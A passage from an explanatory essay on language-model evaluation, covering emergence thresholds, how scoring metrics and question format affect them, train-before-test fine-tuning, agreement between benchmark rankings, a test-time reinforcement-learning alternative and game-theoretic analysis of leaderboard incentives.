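| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

On MMLU the threshold falls by a factor of 23, from about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. On GSM8K it falls by a factor of 17, but only with five times as many examples. The need for more examples makes sense if models mainly learn a format from MMLU practice but have to learn some arithmetic reasoning from GSM8K practice.

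In the abstract of the first version, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote that instances of emergence "largely vanish" after the adjustment. In the ICLR version, they wrote that these instances disappear gradually as models train on the task. This still slightly overstates the result, which is that the threshold for emergence moves to smaller scales. MMLU still has a threshold after models train on 64,000 examples. Only two of the 34 older models, Pythia 70M and 160M, used less compute than that threshold, so there is hardly any data to show whether more training on the task would remove it. The improvement in the straight-line fit is partly the same finding, because once nearly every model is above the threshold, there is almost no flat stretch to worsen the fit.

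### Metric, difficulty or format

In the best-known sceptical account of emergence, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute it to the way researchers score models. They assume a model improves smoothly at predicting each token. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, each digit is one token, and the evaluator gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, its chance of credit is roughly p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score jumps from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5. They found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic, and also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

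For multiple-choice questions they recommend the Brier score, which uses the probabilities a model gives to the options. The score for a question is the sum of the squared differences between each option's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). These scores are averaged over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the liver 34%, the pancreas 30% and the other two organs 18% each. It gets the insulin question wrong, with a Brier score of 0.67. If the liver and the pancreas swap probabilities, accuracy on the question jumps from 0 to 1, while the Brier score only improves to 0.59. On the BIG-Bench tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown sudden jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps disappeared under this metric.

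The choice of metric explains some cases of emergence, but not the one on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp improvement there when they used the Brier score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found the same with both the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. They caution that a better Brier score does not always mean a better model. A model that always puts 100% on "A" averages 1.5 and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, where lower is better, though neither is more accurate than chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that changing the metric makes emergence disappear, pointing to jumps that remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation.

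Question format better explains why some abilities seem to emerge at a certain scale. Accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag shows no threshold with cloze scoring. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, a threshold appeared at around 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs, and it stayed there when they switched to the Brier score. Neither the knowledge the questions require nor the metric can explain that threshold. The researchers recommend cloze scoring for forecasting scores on knowledge tests from small models.

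Du and colleagues offer difficulty as a rival explanation. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same corpus and compared them by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese benchmarks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size. But on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, scores improved smoothly from the start. If the format were the only obstacle, RACE should have had a threshold too. They suggest that RACE is easier because the model can find the answer in a passage. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation either, because ARC and HellaSwag gain a threshold when the same questions are put in a different format. Perhaps models need to handle the format and have a reasonable grasp of the content before they score above chance.

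Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, independently found that practice moves the threshold. They fine-tuned snapshots of the OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The curve kept its shape, flat and then rising, but the bend came at weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. They describe the movement with a formula:

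E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

Here E is the pretraining loss at which scores rise above chance, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are constants they fit to the data. Setting D to the small number of examples in a prompt gives a forecast of E for a model that has not been fine-tuned.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt forecast the thresholds that the larger models later crossed, using only the 3-billion-parameter snapshots, all of which had near-trivial scores when prompted. The forecasts worked for up to about four times the compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about twice on the other two benchmarks. They are useful because fine-tuned scores only describe models trained for the task. A general model without that training still has to reach a threshold before it acquires an ability, and the formula can be used to estimate that threshold, though not very far ahead.

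Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability a model already has or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway. The cloze results on MMLU support the first explanation, since small models show some of the knowledge once they no longer have to answer with a letter. There is no comparable evidence for GSM8K.

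## Fine-tuning every model before testing: later evidence and objections

An obvious objection to fine-tuning every model before testing is that training on the test task can make a model better at that task, and then there is no reason to discount the improvement.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) reply in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that direct evaluation, or testing a model as released, measures how well it performs now. Train-before-test, their version of the 2024 adjustment, instead measures model potential, or how well a model performs after standard preparation.

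A hospital that wants a chatbot running next week should look at direct scores, regardless of how the models achieved them. If it plans to fine-tune a model on its own records, potential is the better guide, because the fine-tuning will supply practice that some models lack. Potential is also the better guide for developers choosing between snapshots of a half-trained model or between data mixtures. Zhang divides the uses in much the same way in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*.

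This reply is a large concession, since most people use models without fine-tuning them. Zhang and colleagues accept that and offer train-before-test as a complement to direct evaluation. The case for it then depends on whether a model's potential is stable across benchmarks.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 61 base and instruction-tuned models with at most 14 billion parameters, using 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. The 2024 adjustment had used practice questions from other sources, but they trained on up to 50,000 examples from each benchmark's own training set, going through them five times. For every model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This partly answers the worry that using the same training settings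 for every model would favour some of them. The study required 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

To compare two benchmarks' rankings they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Under direct evaluation, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in opposite orders 24% of the time on average. After fine-tuning, τ averaged 0.76 and that share fell to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

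For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84 after fine-tuning. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words, had an average τ with the other benchmarks of only 0.23 before fine-tuning and 0.74 after. Qwen 1.5 14B ranked 50th on NQ-Open as released, one place behind a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters, and 14th after fine-tuning.

Two of the study's choices probably make train-before-test look somewhat better than it is. The models got no worked examples in the prompt, so some of the disagreement under direct evaluation may come from format mistakes that a few examples would fix with much less computation. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. Dropping them was reasonable, but it removed cases where the method might have done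 badly.

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that leaderboards combining many tasks work like elections, and that adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. This should matter less the more similarly the tasks rank the models.

Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the scores. The first component is the weighted sum of the 24 scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It accounted for 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after fine-tuning. Among the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%.

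They call the fine-tuned table "essentially rank one", meaning a single number per model nearly reproduces all its scores. That seems generous for 86%. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and big models tend to beat small ones at everything, so a dominant first component is unsurprising. The size range was the same before fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain the increase. But one number might be much less useful for separating models of similar size, which is the comparison most people care about.

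*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analysed reported scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors were needed to predict missing scores well. The first is general capability, and the second is a lean towards some domains over others, which the paper says can also be related to task preparation. But if a developer has spent years making its models good at mathematics, their lean towards mathematics is a real difference in ability. The scores alone don't show whether a lean reflects practice for the test or deeper skill.

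### Whether fine-tuning creates the agreement

Heavy fine-tuning might make rankings agree for an uninteresting reason, for example because it favours the models that respond best to it. Zhang and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange posts and scientific preprints from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining.

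For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning predicted benchmark rankings after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have produced these rankings, since perplexity had already put the models in a similar order. Model size must account for part of this agreement, as larger models generally predict text better and score higher on benchmarks.

For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51. The researchers explain that instruction tuning raises benchmark scores but makes a model worse at predicting general text, so perplexity is no longer a good measure. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves 24 of the 61 models without a convincing check.

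Agreement between benchmarks also doesn't prove that they measure what people want to know. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* uses "construct" for the hidden property that a score is supposed to reflect, such as reasoning ability. Two benchmarks could agree because both reflect reasoning, or because both reflect how readily a model learns to answer quiz questions from thousands of examples. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple choice. A stronger test would be whether potential predicts success at a very different kind of task, such as a long piece of office work.

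### The choice of fine-tuning data

An outside group has found a more practical weakness, which is that a model's score can depend on the choice of fine-tuning data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points across the four collections.

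They ran this test on only one model, so it doesn't show that the ranking of models would change. A poor collection might lower every model's score by a similar amount. The test also used only a thousand examples, compared with 600,000 problems in the 2024 adjustment for GSM8K, and the choice of data may matter less with much more training. Still, two evaluators who chose different data could not compare their scores.

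Wang and Heckel's substitute needs no training set. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer and earns a reward for getting it right. This mainly teaches it the format, such as where to put the final answer.
2. The model practises on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers. It generates 32 responses to each question, and those that match the most common answer earn the reward. If 14 responses to the baker problem say 22 and no other number comes up as often, those 14 are rewarded.

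The second stage works only if the model is already right more often than it makes any particular mistake. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a benchmark of hospital cases, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. That answer won the vote even when it was wrong, and the model's accuracy ended up at 25%.

Training on the test questions resembles contamination, even without the answers. To check for overfitting, the researchers trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves, and the scores were nearly identical. The method also made rankings agree more closely, raising the correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, from 0.58 to 0.91.

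The method was also faster than conventional fine-tuning in the one case the researchers timed. Testing a model with 600 million parameters on GSM8K took 19 minutes. Adding the method's two stages brought the total to 6.6 times that, while conventional fine-tuning on the collections used in 2024 brought it to 32 times. But majority voting works poorly for programming tasks, where two correct programs can look quite different, and the researchers have not tried the method on tasks that require a model to take a series of actions.

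### Base models and their reasoning variants

Wang and Heckel then applied their method to models fine-tuned for reasoning. According to the original papers, variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through the two stages, the average gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the variants. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task.

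The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the variants' gain is easy to reproduce. Their procedure trains the base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, which is roughly how developers made several of the variants. As with GSM8K in the 2024 study, the fact that the base model catches up doesn't show that the gain was superficial.

The "before" and "after" scores also come from different test conditions, because Wang and Heckel took the "before" scores from the original papers. In a similar comparison on MATH500, a small Llama base model rose from a reported 0.6% to 40.5%, while its reasoning variant fell from a reported 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra training shouldn't make a model worse, so some of the narrowing may come from the change in conditions. For example, Wang and Heckel capped responses at 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length.

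DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead over the base model. Its developers had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this adds ability that practice at the task can't. The result is useful because it apparently shows that an advantage other than compute can survive the adjustment, which the 2024 study never showed.

The hospital benchmark best shows what direct evaluation can miss. Models must diagnose a patient from the history, examination, laboratory results and scans. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, rose from 69.4% to 86% after the two stages, and two Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors. Conventional train-before-test would have required clinicians to write a training set first.

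### The leaderboard as a game

So far, the developers' behaviour has been taken as given. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, ask how developers would respond if an evaluator adopted the method, which they call tune-before-test. They treat a leaderboard as a game. The evaluator first announces an amount of tuning, Δ, that every model will receive. Each developer i then chooses how much extra benchmark-specific training, eᵢ, to do. Its model has an underlying quality qᵢ, which the evaluator can't see, and the outcome is

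score = v(qᵢ, Δ + eᵢ)

payoff = R(rank) − c(eᵢ)

where v turns quality and training into a score, R is the reward for a place on the leaderboard and c is the cost of the extra training. The rewards are users and attention, and for researchers also recognition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that researchers justify new algorithms largely by beating the best existing score.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer would gain by deviating alone. Suppose two developers compete, and one has a slightly weaker model. First place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and the weaker model can take the lead with extra training that costs 1. If neither developer does extra training, the weaker model's developer gains by paying the 1. The stronger model's developer then trains a little more to retake the lead, and both keep adding training until the prize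 is no longer worth the cost to the weaker model's developer, who stops. The stronger model's developer can then stop too, and the race starts again, so they never reach an equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues prove this for any number of models. At an equilibrium, models must rank by quality, because a better model can reach any given score with less training. The developer in last place therefore gains nothing from extra training and does none. The next one up can then keep its place without extra training, and so on to the top. The only possible equilibrium is one where nobody does extra training, and even that is not an equilibrium if any developer can overtake the one above it for less than the higher place is worth.

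The theorem that current benchmarks have no equilibrium holds only under a condition, which the abstract leaves out. If overtaking is expensive everywhere, ordinary testing does have an equilibrium. The proof also covers only pure strategies, in which developers don't randomize. The condition for instability is easiest to meet when scores are close together, as on benchmarks that are nearly solved or still very hard.

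Tuning every model first makes overtaking more expensive because practice has diminishing returns. With enough common tuning, no place is worth the cost of taking it. Doing no extra training is then the unique equilibrium, and the ranking follows quality. The proof assumes that:

- developers know each other's model quality, and scores contain no noise;
- the cost of extra training rises at a constant or increasing rate;
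- a better model scores higher after the same amount of training;
- training has diminishing returns and scores level off;
- a weaker model's need for extra training doesn't shrink as the target score rises;
- ties never favour the weaker model.

The third assumption is that better models always score higher after equal training. It follows directly that equal training will rank them correctly, so the theorem can't show that potential is the right thing to measure. The game also doesn't account for developers building models that respond unusually well to tuning, which seems likely in practice if they know it is coming.

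As an illustration, Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They fitted a curve to each model's accuracy and calculated how much extra training it would take to change the ranking. With no common tuning, it would take 18 steps of eight examples each. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, it would take 384,668 steps.

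The second number is a long extrapolation, because the experiment stopped at 3,000 steps and the curves had to be extended to almost 130 times that. Each model is also at least twice the size of the next smallest. Neighbours on a real leaderboard are often much closer in quality, so overtaking would take fewer steps. The direction of the effect is believable, but the number shouldn't be used to plan a leaderboard.

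*Strategic Evaluation*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, starts from the same problem but proposes a different remedy. They worry that developers neglect abilities that no public benchmark covers, and fine-tuning every model on the same data for a known benchmark would not change that. They propose that the evaluator draw tasks at random from a private pool. A developer who can't predict the test does best by preparing for everything that might plausibly be on it.

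Keeping test tasks secret also has drawbacks. A score based on one hidden task is noisy, but testing on more tasks shows developers more of the hidden pool each round, until they can specialize again. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task. Evaluators could also fine-tune every model for the secret task before testing, but this would reveal something about the task to anyone who could inspect the tuned models.

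### Cost, access and adoption

Train-before-test requires fine-tuning every model on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could save money by using fewer benchmarks, since each ranking would better predict the others. An average τ of 0.76 partly supports this argument, but an evaluator who needs to distinguish two closely matched models would still want several benchmarks.

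Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include one. Wang and Heckel's method avoids this problem, but both approaches require training the model, and some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers, which may be fair but doesn't help anyone trying to compare those models today. Even where a provider sells fine-tuning, an evaluator might not be able to apply the same procedure to every model.

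LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* leaderboard applies the method for people choosing a model to fine-tune. A limited search found no evaluator of frontier models using it in 2026. Developers have little reason to volunteer for it, because they largely control how the public sees their models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how comparisons have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where developers choose which benchmarks to highlight.

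Frontier evaluation has also been moving away from the kind of test that train-before-test was designed for. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline benchmark scores were very close. According to Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, people learned which to use by working with them, and the models differed in usability and in behaviour over long tasks. Train-before-test would need a standard training set for these qualities, and it is not obvious what that set would contain.
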